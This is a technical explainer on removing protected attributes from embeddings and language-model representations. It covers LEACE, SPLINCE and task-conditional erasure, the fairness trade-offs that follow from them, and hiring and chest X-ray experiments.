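If the codes were independent of race, about one sample in 20 would fail the test by chance, whatever the sample size. BERT's original vectors failed every time, even with 1,000 tweets, so the autoencoder had removed most of the dependence. But some remained, and samples of 1,000 were too small to show it. An employer that ran the same test on its 1,000 applicants could easily find that its vectors pass even though they still depend on sex.

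## What erasure costs when the attribute and legitimate features are entangled

In the running example, a bare record of who is qualified predicts sex with an AUROC of 0.65. He and colleagues call this kind of inference imputation: someone who knows W guesses Z from W alone, without needing a representation. When W and Z are both yes-or-no, imputation can reach an AUROC of at most

1/2 + |β|/2

where β is the share of men who have W minus the share of women who have it. Here β is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, which gives 0.65.

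Conditional leakage is what X reveals about gender beyond what W reveals. To measure it, an auditor compares only people with the same W. The conditional AUROC is the chance that an attacker who knows W gives a random man a higher "male" score than a random woman with the same qualification status. If X reveals nothing beyond W, the conditional AUROC is 0.5.

An employer might be content with removing only the conditional leakage, since editing a vector can't change who holds the qualification. LEACE and the nonlinear erasers described so far are designed to hide sex even from people who would infer it only from the qualification, which requires removing some information about the qualification too.

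### Why the aims conflict

Suppose a linear model gives qualified applicants 10 points on average and unqualified applicants 0, whatever their sex. If 60% of men and 30% of women are qualified, men average 6 points and women 3. Linear guardedness requires the two averages to be equal, so an eraser that achieves it has to change these scores. The table shows some ways to change them.

| Average score | Original | Keep the 10-point gap | Change the gap | Close the gap |
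|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 10 | 8.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Unqualified men | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Qualified women | 10 | 11.5 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Unqualified women | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| All men | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| All women | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

If the gap between people with and without the qualification stays at 10 points in both groups, women must score 3 points more on average than men with the same qualification. If unqualified men and women are to score the same, the gap must be 10 points for women and 5 for men, so qualified women score 5 points more than qualified men. Whether an employer may lawfully use either set of scores is a separate question. Equally qualified men and women get the same average score only if the gap is zero, and then the average no longer depends on the qualification.

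He and colleagues proved in 2026 that every linear score faces this choice. If W and Z are associated, a score cannot have all of these properties:

- Men and women have the same average.
- Men and women with the same W have the same average.
- People with W and people without it have different averages.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose that men and women with the same W do have the same average. Call it g₁ for people with W and g₀ for people without it.
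2. Let π₁ be the share of men who have W and π₀ the share of women. Men average g₀ + π₁(g₁ − g₀), and women average g₀ + π₀(g₁ − g₀).
3. The two averages differ by (π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀). Hiding Z overall requires this to be zero. Since W and Z are associated, π₁ − π₀ is not zero, so g₁ must equal g₀, and the score's average no longer separates people with W from people without it.

The argument does not depend on how the eraser works, how many dimensions X has or how many people the employer has labelled, so a better linear method would not help.

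Full independence leads to the same conflict for any predictor. The argument now uses the share of people whose score falls within a given range instead of an average. If the score carries no information about sex beyond the qualification, this share is h₁ for qualified people of either sex and h₀ for unqualified people. The shares for all men and all women then differ by (π₁ − π₀)(h₁ − h₀). Full independence makes this difference zero for every range, so when π₁ ≠ π₀, qualified and unqualified people have identical distributions of scores.

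Smola and Smola (2026) proved this version for learned features in *The Pokémon Theorem*. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for classifiers. A classifier can have both equal selection rates and equal error rates across groups only if the groups have the same share of qualified people or the classifier guesses at random.

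One of the earlier codes that achieved full independence already had this conflict. It gave an A to every qualified applicant and to 150 unqualified women, so any unqualified applicant with an A must be a woman.

Full independence does not prevent conditional leakage, even when W and Z are unrelated. Suppose half of each sex were qualified, and a code was 1 for qualified men and unqualified women and 0 for everyone else. Half of each sex would have a 1, so the code would be independent of sex, but anyone who knew whether an applicant was qualified could work out their sex from the code.

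### What a compromise costs

Zhao and Gordon (2019) show in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if an employer selects men and women at the same rate, the error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference between their shares of qualified people. For example, suppose 60% of men and 30% of women are qualified. If the employer hires a share s of each group, it misjudges at least |0.6 − s| of the men and at least |s − 0.3| of the women, and these add up to at least 0.3.

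Hiring 45% of each sex achieves this minimum. The employer rejects 75 qualified men and hires 75 unqualified women, which gives an error rate of 15% in each group. It could shift errors from one group to the other, but it could not get both rates below 15%.

Smola and Smola extend the analysis to partial erasure. For a yes-or-no decision, their limit is

signal ≤ (ε + ρ) / |π₁ − π₀|

The signal is how much more often the employer hires qualified people than unqualified people within a group. ε is the difference between men's and women's hiring rates. ρ is the larger of two such differences, one among qualified people and the other among unqualified people.

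Hiring exactly the qualified applicants gives a signal of 1, with ε at 0.3 and ρ at 0, which just meets the limit. If the employer allowed ε and ρ to total only 0.1, the signal could be at most a third. The employer could reach this maximum by giving each qualified applicant a one-in-three chance of a job, which would hire 20% of the men and 10% of the women. No other rule within that total has a stronger signal in either group, though nobody would recommend this one. If the shares of qualified men and women differed by only 3 percentage points, a total of 0.03 would be enough for a signal of 1.

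Smola and Smola also trained three kinds of fair encoder on income and criminal-justice data. None exceeded the theoretical limit, and most fell well short of it. Much of what these methods lose in practice is therefore avoidable.

### Where the three points come from

LEACE does not add points to anyone's score on purpose. To see how the shift arises, suppose X has two coordinates. One is the qualification score, 10 or 0. The other is a name score, which is 1 for men and −1 for women. The covariances with sex are 0.75 and 0.5, so the only linear combination that LEACE can keep is a multiple of

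qualification score − 1.5 × name score

A model fitted to the erased vectors can use nothing else. Qualified men get 8.5, qualified women 11.5, unqualified men −1.5 and unqualified women 1.5, as in the "keep the gap" column. LEACE has used the names to cancel the men's advantage in qualifications. Anyone who looks at the erased number can still tell men from women, because each of the four values belongs to one sex, but logistic regression cannot separate them.

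With real data, scores vary around these averages, so the shift makes some people harder to rank. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. The shift cuts a qualified man's average lead over an unqualified woman from 10 points to 7, so his chance of outscoring her falls from 92% to 84%. A qualified woman's chance of outscoring an unqualified man rises to 97%.

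These changes do not balance out, because there are 105,000 possible pairs of a qualified man and an unqualified woman but only 30,000 of a qualified woman and an unqualified man. The overall AUROC for the qualification therefore falls from 0.92 to 0.89. He and colleagues give a general formula for this loss. It uses only statistics from before the erasure, so an organisation can estimate the loss in advance. In their experiment with faces, the estimates for linear probes were close to the measured losses.

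### Why SPLINCE does not escape

One remedy is to protect W during erasure. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE (originally SPLICE) to do this. Like LEACE, SPLINCE makes the smallest linear edit to X that reduces its covariance with Z to zero, but with the added constraint that X's covariance with W stays unchanged. Both constraints can be met unless the two covariances point in the same direction, as they do when X is a single number.

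SPLINCE thus hides Z overall and keeps a linear signal of W. By the theorem, men and women with the same W must then have different average vectors, so preserving the signal of W guarantees some conditional leakage.

SPLINCE may not even improve predictions. Holstege and colleagues prove that two erasers that remove the same direction lead to identical predictions if someone then retrains a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). In the example with names, LEACE and SPLINCE output different multiples of the same combination, and retraining rescales the classifier's weights to compensate.

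The choice does matter when the classifier stays fixed or its training includes such a penalty. Holstege and colleagues tested several Llama language models without retraining them, on prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". They measured how strongly the choice between "he" and "she" depended on stereotypes about an occupation and on facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. The figures for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 show how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplied the odds of "he":

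| | Stereotype score | Factual score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

Both erasers removed the stereotype effect and slightly reversed it. SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect, although it left that effect much larger than it was before erasure. This is a good result for editing a finished language model, but SPLINCE is likely to help much less when an employer trains a new hiring model on erased vectors.

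### Erasing only what W does not explain

Because the conflict comes from the goal, He and colleagues chose a different one. Their method, task-conditional LEACE, removes differences between men and women with the same W but allows differences that W explains.

The derivation starts by splitting the covariance between X and Z into parts:

Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀)

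Here q is the share of people who are qualified. c₁ is the covariance between X and Z among qualified people, and c₀ is the covariance among unqualified people. ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of men in those two groups, and m₁ and m₀ are the groups' average vectors. The terms with c₀ and c₁ are the linear conditional leakage. The last term exists because qualified people have a different average vector from unqualified people and are more often men.

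The original 10-point score has no conditional leakage, so c₀ and c₁ are both zero. The last term, 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.303 × 10 = 0.75, is the score's entire covariance with sex.

LEACE makes the total zero. If m₁ and m₀ still differ after the edit, the last term is not zero, so c₀ or c₁ has to be nonzero to cancel it. Task-conditional LEACE instead makes c₀ and c₁ zero and leaves the last term alone. Its formula is

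r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P_c Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

This is the LEACE formula, except that P_c projects onto two directions, Σ^(−1/2)c₀ and Σ^(−1/2)c₁, instead of one. It is the smallest linear edit that meets the new goal, because it is equivalent to running ordinary LEACE on two artificial labels. The first label is Z − ρ₁ for qualified people, the second is Z − ρ₀ for unqualified people, and each is 0 for everyone else. Erasing both labels removes the differences between men and women within each group.

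In the example with names, the qualification score does not differ between equally qualified men and women, but the name score does. The method therefore removes the independent part of the name score and leaves the qualification score unchanged, so qualified people of both sexes keep their 10 points.

Fitting the eraser requires W and Z for each person, but applying it to new applicants requires neither. Earlier work such as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) imposed a similar condition while training the encoder, whereas task-conditional LEACE edits the vectors of an already trained encoder.

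The method deliberately leaves part of the link with Z in place. After the edit,

Cov(r(X), Z) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) Cov(r(X), W)

so a linear probe for sex will still do better than guessing whenever the vectors carry a linear signal of the qualification. An auditor who expects 0.5 will think the eraser has failed. The method also leaves any nonlinear conditional leakage, which nobody intends, because its guarantee covers only averages.

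### The chest X-ray experiment

He and colleagues tested the method on 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. W was pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. Z was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air. A tube reveals that a patient has had invasive treatment, although it is not a protected attribute in discrimination law. In the scenario, a hospital wants to share vectors that help others detect pneumothorax without disclosing who has been treated.

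| | Chest tube | No chest tube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 | 3,196 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 | 16,041 |
| Total | 1,423 | 17,814 | 19,237 |

About 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one. This makes β about 0.77, much higher than in the running example, and the diagnosis alone predicts a tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

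The main encoder was RAD-DINO, pretrained on other chest X-rays. As in the face experiment, the researchers used different people's data for fitting, training and testing, and attacked with logistic regression and a small neural network. They reported the result of whichever attacker did better on validation data. For the conditional attack, they also gave the attacker the true diagnosis.

| AUROC | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
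|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, attacker sees only the vector | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear probe's score by 0.176, while the conditional version lowered it by only 0.042. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the attack did about equally well against both, so LEACE's larger loss brought no extra protection. An attacker that had learned nothing would rarely have scored above 0.578, so both releases still disclosed a good deal about treatment.

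Most of the performance loss occurred where the theory predicts. The original linear probe had an AUROC of 0.949 for distinguishing treated pneumothoraces from images with neither condition. LEACE reduced this to 0.614, while the conditional version reduced it only to 0.887.

The conditional version was also better at detecting untreated pneumothoraces, with an AUROC of 0.854 against 0.808 for LEACE and 0.886 before erasure. This suggests that its advantage doesn't come only from letting the probe use the tube as a shortcut to the diagnosis. That shortcut would be little use to a doctor, who already knows about patients with tubes.

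The neural network's performance dropped very little under either method. LEACE had made the association unusable by linear models but had not removed it, so hospitals that used linear models had nearly all of the performance loss, and an attacker with a neural network could still infer the protected attribute fairly well.

The evidence comes from one pair of labels at one hospital, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. The conditional version had to estimate one of its two directions, in 768 dimensions, from about 100 such images. This small sample is probably why, among patients without a pneumothorax, logistic regression detected tubes slightly better after the conditional version (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608).

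A later test supports that explanation. The researchers fitted each eraser on the same vectors the hospital would release, which removes the sampling error. Logistic regression scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after the conditional version. The neural network's conditional AUROC also fell further, to 0.655 compared with 0.740. The researchers did not measure diagnostic accuracy in this setting.

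With two other encoders, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, the conditional version again avoided about three-quarters of the linear loss. It also raised conditional leakage slightly but detectably, by 0.025 and 0.023 respectively. In the face experiment, it had an advantage only for strongly associated attribute pairs, and the average improvement over all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Organisations with weakly associated labels have little reason to prefer it for accuracy.

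### Two audits that miss the leak

The LEACE release passed two common audits even though it revealed who had a tube.

One used a linear probe on the eraser's own data, where LEACE guarantees a score of 0.5.

In the other, the hospital compares an attack on the vectors with what the diagnosis alone reveals. This seems more sensible because it allows for imputation. A score above the 0.886 available from the diagnosis would have proved conditional leakage, but the attack's score of 0.804 doesn't establish whether the vectors disclose anything extra.

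The comparison fails because the overall AUROC is computed over pairs of one patient with a tube and one without, and about 80% of those pairs have different diagnoses. LEACE makes an attacker worse at ranking patients with different diagnoses, which lowers the overall AUROC, but the attacker can still pick out the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

The example with names is an extreme case of this. After LEACE, ranking applicants by the one remaining combination predicts sex with an AUROC of at most 0.58, below the 0.65 from the qualification alone. Yet among qualified applicants, the combination separates women from men perfectly, because its value is 11.5 for every woman and 8.5 for every man.

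The overall attack also ranks the two erasers in the wrong order. It scored 0.857 against the conditional version, so a hospital relying on it would choose LEACE and lose diagnostic accuracy without gaining conditional privacy. He and colleagues recommend reporting the conditional AUROC for nonlinear attackers, separately for each value of W, alongside the score that W alone achieves.

### How orthogonalisation can make leakage worse

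In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) proposed another way to remove protected information from chest X-ray vectors. They use linear regression to predict each coordinate from patients' age, sex and race, and keep only the part the regression cannot predict. Unlike LEACE, this method requires the protected attributes of every new patient.

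Using only linear probes, Weber and colleagues found that the AUROC for predicting sex from one set of vectors fell from 0.979 to 0.507, which is close to chance. They concluded that predicting the protected attributes was no longer feasible, but their tests did not rule out prediction with nonlinear probes.

Several of the same researchers later showed, in *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-linearities* (Rügamer, Kolb et al., 2024), that even with this method, protected attributes can still influence predictions when a model applies a nonlinear function to its score, as logistic regression does. In one test, the method reduced the coefficient for age from 2.237 to 0.453, which was still highly significant. Their extended version brought it close to zero.

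He and colleagues found a more serious problem when they applied the original method to the Dunedin X-rays with chest tubes as the protected attribute. The neural network's conditional AUROC went up:

| Encoder | Original vectors | After orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 |

With a single yes-or-no attribute, the method subtracts their group's average vector from each person's vector. In the running example, it would subtract 6 points from every man's qualification score and 3 from every woman's. Qualified men would then score 4 and qualified women 7, while unqualified men would score −6 and unqualified women −3.

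The original score revealed no more about sex than the qualification did, but the corrected score identifies everyone's sex because the correction depends on sex. The same thing happens with the X-rays. Part of the average difference between patients with and without tubes is due to the diagnosis, so subtracting the whole difference gives patients with the same diagnosis different vectors depending on whether they have a tube.

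### When the task label is biased

Task-conditional erasure preserves whatever the organisation chooses as W. He and colleagues call W the "authorized" task, which makes sense when hospitals have agreed to share vectors for one diagnosis. But an employer has usually authorised W on its own, and its records may reflect the treatment that the erasure is supposed to correct.

Benson, Li and Shue (2021), in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied 30,000 management-track employees at a large retail chain. Women received higher performance ratings than men but lower potential ratings, and the difference in potential ratings accounted for 30–50% of the promotion gap. The lower ratings seem to have been inaccurate forecasts, because women went on to outperform men with the same potential rating. According to Somers, writing for MIT Sloan, women's potential ratings were 8.3% lower on average,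 and women were 14% less likely to be promoted.

If that employer used "high potential" as W, a task-conditional eraser would preserve the bias in the ratings. It might also remove evidence in the women's favour. Among people with the same rating, better performance is a sign that someone is a woman, so the eraser would treat it as conditional leakage.

In the running example, suppose 300 women are really qualified, the same as the number of men, but managers recorded only 150 of them as qualified. The AUROC of 0.65 that conditional erasure allows would then come entirely from the managers' mistakes. Among the applicants recorded as unqualified, 150 of the 350 women but none of the 200 men would really be qualified, so the eraser would remove some of the evidence of real ability.

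With full independence, the erased vectors would predict the managers' records less well in this case. The theorem does not require any loss in predicting who is really qualified, because men and women are equally qualified. Measuring the cost of erasure against an inaccurate label can therefore be misleading.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* tested this kind of error by changing favourable labels to unfavourable ones for members of disadvantaged groups in the training data. Biased labels combined with proxies could do far more harm than having few members of the group in the data. The researchers could see the harm because they left the test labels unchanged. If an employer's managers made the same mistakes in all its records, the employer has no clean test set, and its biased model will appear accurate.

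Collecting more data does not help either. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that it only makes a model better at reproducing a flawed target. Zero conditional leakage is a fairness criterion that depends on the target, and the book calls such criteria "either meaningless or downright misleading" when the discrimination occurs in the target.

The right response depends on why the label differs between groups. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes two cases in lending. With historical bias, women repay less often because of past discrimination, for instance in pay. With measurement bias, they repay as often as men but the records are wrong. In this example, conventional remedies were effective against measurement bias only if they left out the protected attribute or equalised approval rates.

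Measurement bias is a reason to distrust W and find a better label. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer that measures employee quality by past salaries, which builds existing pay gaps into its definition of quality. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) recommends asking whether a measure captures its intended concept before arguing about which definition of fairness to apply to it.

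Historical bias is harder, because the label may be accurate. If a college used to refuse women, women who lack its qualification may be less able to do the job. Statistics cannot determine whether the employer may still use the qualification as W, because that depends on what employers owe people whom others excluded in the past.

Whoever fits the eraser should not choose W alone. It would be better for the employer to justify W in writing before the fitting and let people from the affected groups challenge it. The employer should also test W against something its managers did not decide. Benson and colleagues could show that the potential ratings were unreliable only because they had data on how people performed afterwards.

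## Whether erasure changes decisions

Discrimination law mainly concerns whom an employer hires, and several steps lie between a vector with the protected attribute erased and that decision. A model turns the vector into a score, a cut-off turns the score into a yes or a no, and sometimes a manager overrules the result. Any of these steps can bring back a gap between groups that erasure seemed to have removed.

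### Equal averages and unequal selection

Suppose an employer applies LEACE and then trains a linear hiring model. Men and women now have the same average score, say 0. Suppose also that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 for men and 0.5 for women. The share of each group that the employer hires depends heavily on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Men hired | Women hired | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
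|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 1.16 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 0.51 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.02 |

With a cut-off of 1, the employer would hire about 79 of 500 men and 11 of 500 women, a ratio far below the four-fifths rule's threshold. With a cut-off of −1, it would hire more women than men. The vectors are linearly guarded in every row.

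Scores can easily be more spread out for one group than for another. If most of the training résumés came from men, the model may have less useful information about women and give them scores closer to the average. LEACE does not correct this, because it only equalises averages.

Sargeant and Magnusson define statistical parity as equal average predictions and state that it produces equal decisions if the same decision rule applies to every group, but the table is a counterexample. *LEACE* also lists statistical parity for every linear classifier as a consequence of linear guardedness, but this too holds only for average scores. Equal averages would guarantee equal expected hiring rates if the employer hired each applicant at random with a probability equal to their score, but few employers would do this. Under other decision rules, the guarantee requires the groups' whole score distributions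 to match.

### Group gaps after erasure

Akbari and colleagues measured two kinds of gap before and after running Obliviator, their nonlinear eraser. The selection gap is the difference between groups in how often a classifier gives a particular answer, averaged over the possible answers. The accuracy gap is the measure from the LEACE experiment, which compares how often the classifier correctly identifies members of each group. The figures are in percentage points:

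| Data | Selection gap, before | After | Accuracy gap, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, BERT | 2.04 | 1.47 | 15.7 | 4.6 |
| Biographies, DeepSeek | 2.05 | 1.20 | 15.2 | 6.6 |
| Tweets that may mention a user | 21.9 | 0.6 | 21.1 | 4.2 |

Obliviator reduced the accuracy gap on BERT's vectors by 70%. LEACE had reduced it by only about a fifth once researchers refitted the profession classifier. Some of Obliviator's improvement may come from making the classifier less accurate, since a classifier that is wrong about everybody has no accuracy gap. In tests by Simai and colleagues, Obliviator made predictions of profession from BERT's vectors much less accurate.

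The 1.47-point selection gap that remains for biographies is larger than it looks, because the predictions are spread over 28 professions and the average profession receives less than 4% of them. If the gap is a plain average over professions, someone could guess gender from the predicted profession alone with a balanced accuracy of about 60%. The vectors were therefore not fully independent of gender at that stage.

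A selection gap can also grow while leakage falls. Akbari and colleagues saw this in tests on skewed samples of happy and sad tweets.

| Accuracy at predicting race | Largest possible selection gap | Measured gap, 60% version | Measured gap, 80% version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50 points | 10.3 | 22.9 |
| 65% | 30 points | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 55% | 10 points | 6.0 | 6.7 |

The second column shows the largest gap possible at each level of leakage. By the earlier rule, when the groups are equal in size, this is twice the best attacker's margin over 50%. The actual gap can be anywhere below that limit. In the 80% version, the sentiment classifier used little of the available racial information when leakage was 65%, and more of it when leakage was 55%.

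Conversely, a model can represent groups differently while its visible behaviour hardly varies. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied three small language models. They found the direction in each model's vectors that separates statements like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" from statements by beginners, and used it to score each model's representation of a user's expertise. Then they asked the models 2,000 work-related questions, adding only that the user was, for example, a man or a woman.

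Demographic details affected the expertise scores more than the reading level of the answers, which responded to income but hardly to race or gender. The evidence is weaker for race and gender than for income, because the differences in expertise scores by race and gender were not significant overall and appeared mainly within particular occupations. Still, in a hiring task, adding the direction to the vectors of Gemma-2-2B raised the hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. A gap that does not appear in one task could therefore matter in another that relies more on judging competence.

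### Editing language models that hire and admit

Some employers now give a résumé to a language model and ask whether to interview the applicant. Researchers with access to the model's internal vectors can edit them while it computes its answer. Two experiments from 2025 did this for race, and one also did it for gender. Their results differ on how well the edit carries over to new settings.

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) invented applicants for university places and jobs, giving each a few qualifications, such as a grade average or years of experience, and a name that suggested the applicant's race. Asking the language models to be fair often had the opposite effect. When Gemma 2B was told not to discriminate in admissions, it became more biased and its acceptance rate fell by 25 percentage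 points.

They then looked for the part of Gemma's vectors that carried race. They trained a 500-dimensional subspace, out of 2,048 dimensions, so that copying its contents from one applicant to another would have the same effect on the decision as swapping their names. At the best layer, this worked for about 85% of test pairs. To remove the bias, they replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races. The table shows Gemma's acceptance rates before and after the edit:

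| Setting | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 58% → 60% | 50% → 63% | 52% → 62% | 62% → 58% |
| Hiring | 64% → 66% | 62% → 68% | 62% → 67% | 70% → 66% |
| Hiring, with the admissions subspace | 67% → 69% | 61% → 70% | 64% → 70% | 71% → 71% |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 42% → 1% | 37% → 5% | 40% → 5% | 44% → 4% |
| Admissions, race stated outright | 68% → 73% | 57% → 76% | 71% → 78% | 19% → 69% |

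The first three rows are fairly encouraging, although in admissions the edit turned a 12-point advantage for white applicants over Black applicants into a 5-point disadvantage. The subspace learned from admissions worked well for hiring, but changing the profile's layout from sentences to a list made Gemma reject nearly everybody. In the last row the gaps narrowed, but averaging the model's entire vector at that layer narrowed them about as much, so the race subspace probably contributed little.

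Deleting the subspace altogether made Gemma reject every job applicant, which gave it a perfect score on the bias measure because it treated all races alike. On a second model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, averaging reduced the bias in admissions by 32% but did not work for hiring.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used 111 real IT résumés and changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman. With a simple prompt that warned against bias, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added a company's name, location and culture description, or told the model to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The gaps favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. They appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models.

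They could edit only the open models. For each layer, they subtracted the average vector for one group from that for the other, using an artificial dataset, and scaled the difference by how much each coordinate normally varies. This gave a direction u of length one for race and another for gender. They then replaced each vector v with

v − (v · u − b) u

for both directions, where b is the midpoint between the two groups. Everyone ends up at roughly the neutral midpoint instead of at zero. Setting the value to zero had badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

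The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, or at Georgetown or Emory. The edit thus transferred from artificial examples with explicit signals to real résumés with indirect ones. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell by less than half a point for two models, by 1.1 points for a third and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

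This edit lacks LEACE's guarantee. The researchers rescaled the direction but not the vectors, so the formula does not generally make the group means equal, and a linear probe might still recover race. The edit changed decisions, as they intended, but may not have erased race from the representation.

Several differences could explain why Karvonen and Marks's edit transferred better than Nguyen and Tan's. They used larger models and changed every layer and every word position, while Nguyen and Tan changed one layer at the last position. The two groups also found their directions in different ways. Nobody has tested these differences separately, so an employer should test an edit on the exact prompt and document format it will use.

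Both experiments are swap tests, which show whether a model uses race or gender but not how hiring rates would differ among real applicants with different qualifications. Karvonen and Marks also did not show that the edited models still picked the best candidates, only that overall acceptance rates barely changed where there had been little bias to begin with.

The direction of the bias depends on the setting. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 versions of 100 résumés for the Singapore job market. The résumés had no names, but they included languages, hobbies and volunteering that suggested ethnicity and gender. The 18 language models they tested could infer these traits and tended to favour Chinese and Caucasian men. An employer that gave men extra points to correct for the American pattern would make this bias worse.

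Language models' explanations are poor evidence of what influenced their decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the race or gender signal changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Tan and colleagues found that asking for explanations may increase the bias.

### Two systems in use

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool found users similar to a list of people an advertiser supplied. After settling a lawsuit with civil rights groups in 2019, the company introduced Special Ad Audiences, a version for housing, job and credit advertisements that did not use age, gender or zip code. Researchers gave both versions the same lists and found that the new version's audiences were skewed by gender and age almost as much as the original's. Meta agreed to stop offering Special Ad Audiences in a 2022 settlement with the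 Justice Department.

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcode. The model still wrongly flagged people with foreign nationality more often than Dutch citizens. After the developers reweighted the training data, that gap nearly disappeared in testing. But in a 2023 pilot with real applications, the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and the city abandoned it.

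Neither system used an eraser on its vectors, so these cases are not direct evidence against erasure. The Facebook case shows that deleting inputs can achieve very little. The Amsterdam case is a more useful warning for anyone fitting an eraser, because the correction worked on the old data but the gap reversed on new people.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

An employer could skip erasure and look for a model that is just as accurate but has a smaller gap in hiring rates. Such models often exist, because two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose the employer in the running example has two imperfect models, each of which selects 450 people:

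| | Qualified men | Qualified women | Unqualified men | Unqualified women | Men's rate | Women's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 260 | 90 | 80 | 20 | 68% | 22% |
| Model B | 235 | 115 | 65 | 35 | 60% | 30% |

Both models select 350 qualified people and 100 unqualified ones. Since 80% of qualified people and 40% of unqualified people do the job well, the employer can expect 320 good workers from either. Model B narrows the gap from 46 points to 30 without reducing that number.

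The case for searching among models is that it looks for less discriminatory alternatives, which matter under American disparate impact law. An employer that has compared many models is also better prepared when a plaintiff proposes an alternative. The search can include a model that uses erasure, so the employer can use both approaches.

However, there is room for improvement only because the models make mistakes. A model that hired exactly the qualified applicants would leave a 30-point gap that no equally accurate model could narrow. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared general language models with a specialised hiring model and concluded that a well-designed model can be both fair and accurate. This is good evidence that some models are less fair and less accurate than they could be, but the two goals still conflict for the best available model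 when qualifications differ between groups.

The model with the smallest measured gap out of a hundred also probably ranks first partly by chance, because with 500 men and 500 women the measured gap has a standard error of about three points. The employer should confirm the result on applicants not used in the search. It should also run a swap test on that model, since a model can narrow the gap by using names to identify women and raise their scores.

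### Building the representation from stated criteria

Isley and colleagues argue for building an embedding from admissions criteria instead of removing gender from a general-purpose one. They built what they call a rubric embedding from their 396 criteria: 335 about academic record, 39 about recommendation letters, 14 about essays and 8 about work history. A language model scored each application on all of them.

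To test the idea, they treated the admissions office's scores as the truth and added an artificial bias, raising men's scores by b points on average and lowering women's by the same amount, with b between 0 and 2.5. They trained models on the biased scores and admitted the top 20%. With ordinary embeddings, the admitted class had almost no women when b was 2.5, and its average true score had fallen too. Rubric embeddings gave the most balanced and best-qualified classes at every level of bias, and changing the gender cues in an application barely changed its predicted score.

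They also proved how the bias gets in. The average amount by which a model prefers the male version of an application is

baseline preference + 2b × (P_m − P_f)

where P_m is the probability of being male that the representation implies for the male version, and P_f is the same for the female version. For ordinary embeddings the difference was 0.912, so at b = 2.5 the model would rate the male version nearly four points higher on a 16-point range. A representation that did not respond to gender cues would make the second term zero.

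That is an argument for erasure as well as for rubrics, because full independence would also make P_m and P_f equal. Isley and colleagues reject erasure because full independence forces equal selection rates, which would penalise women if they were the better-qualified group. They therefore left erasure out of the experiment, so there is no direct comparison, and they did not consider erasers that remove only conditional leakage.

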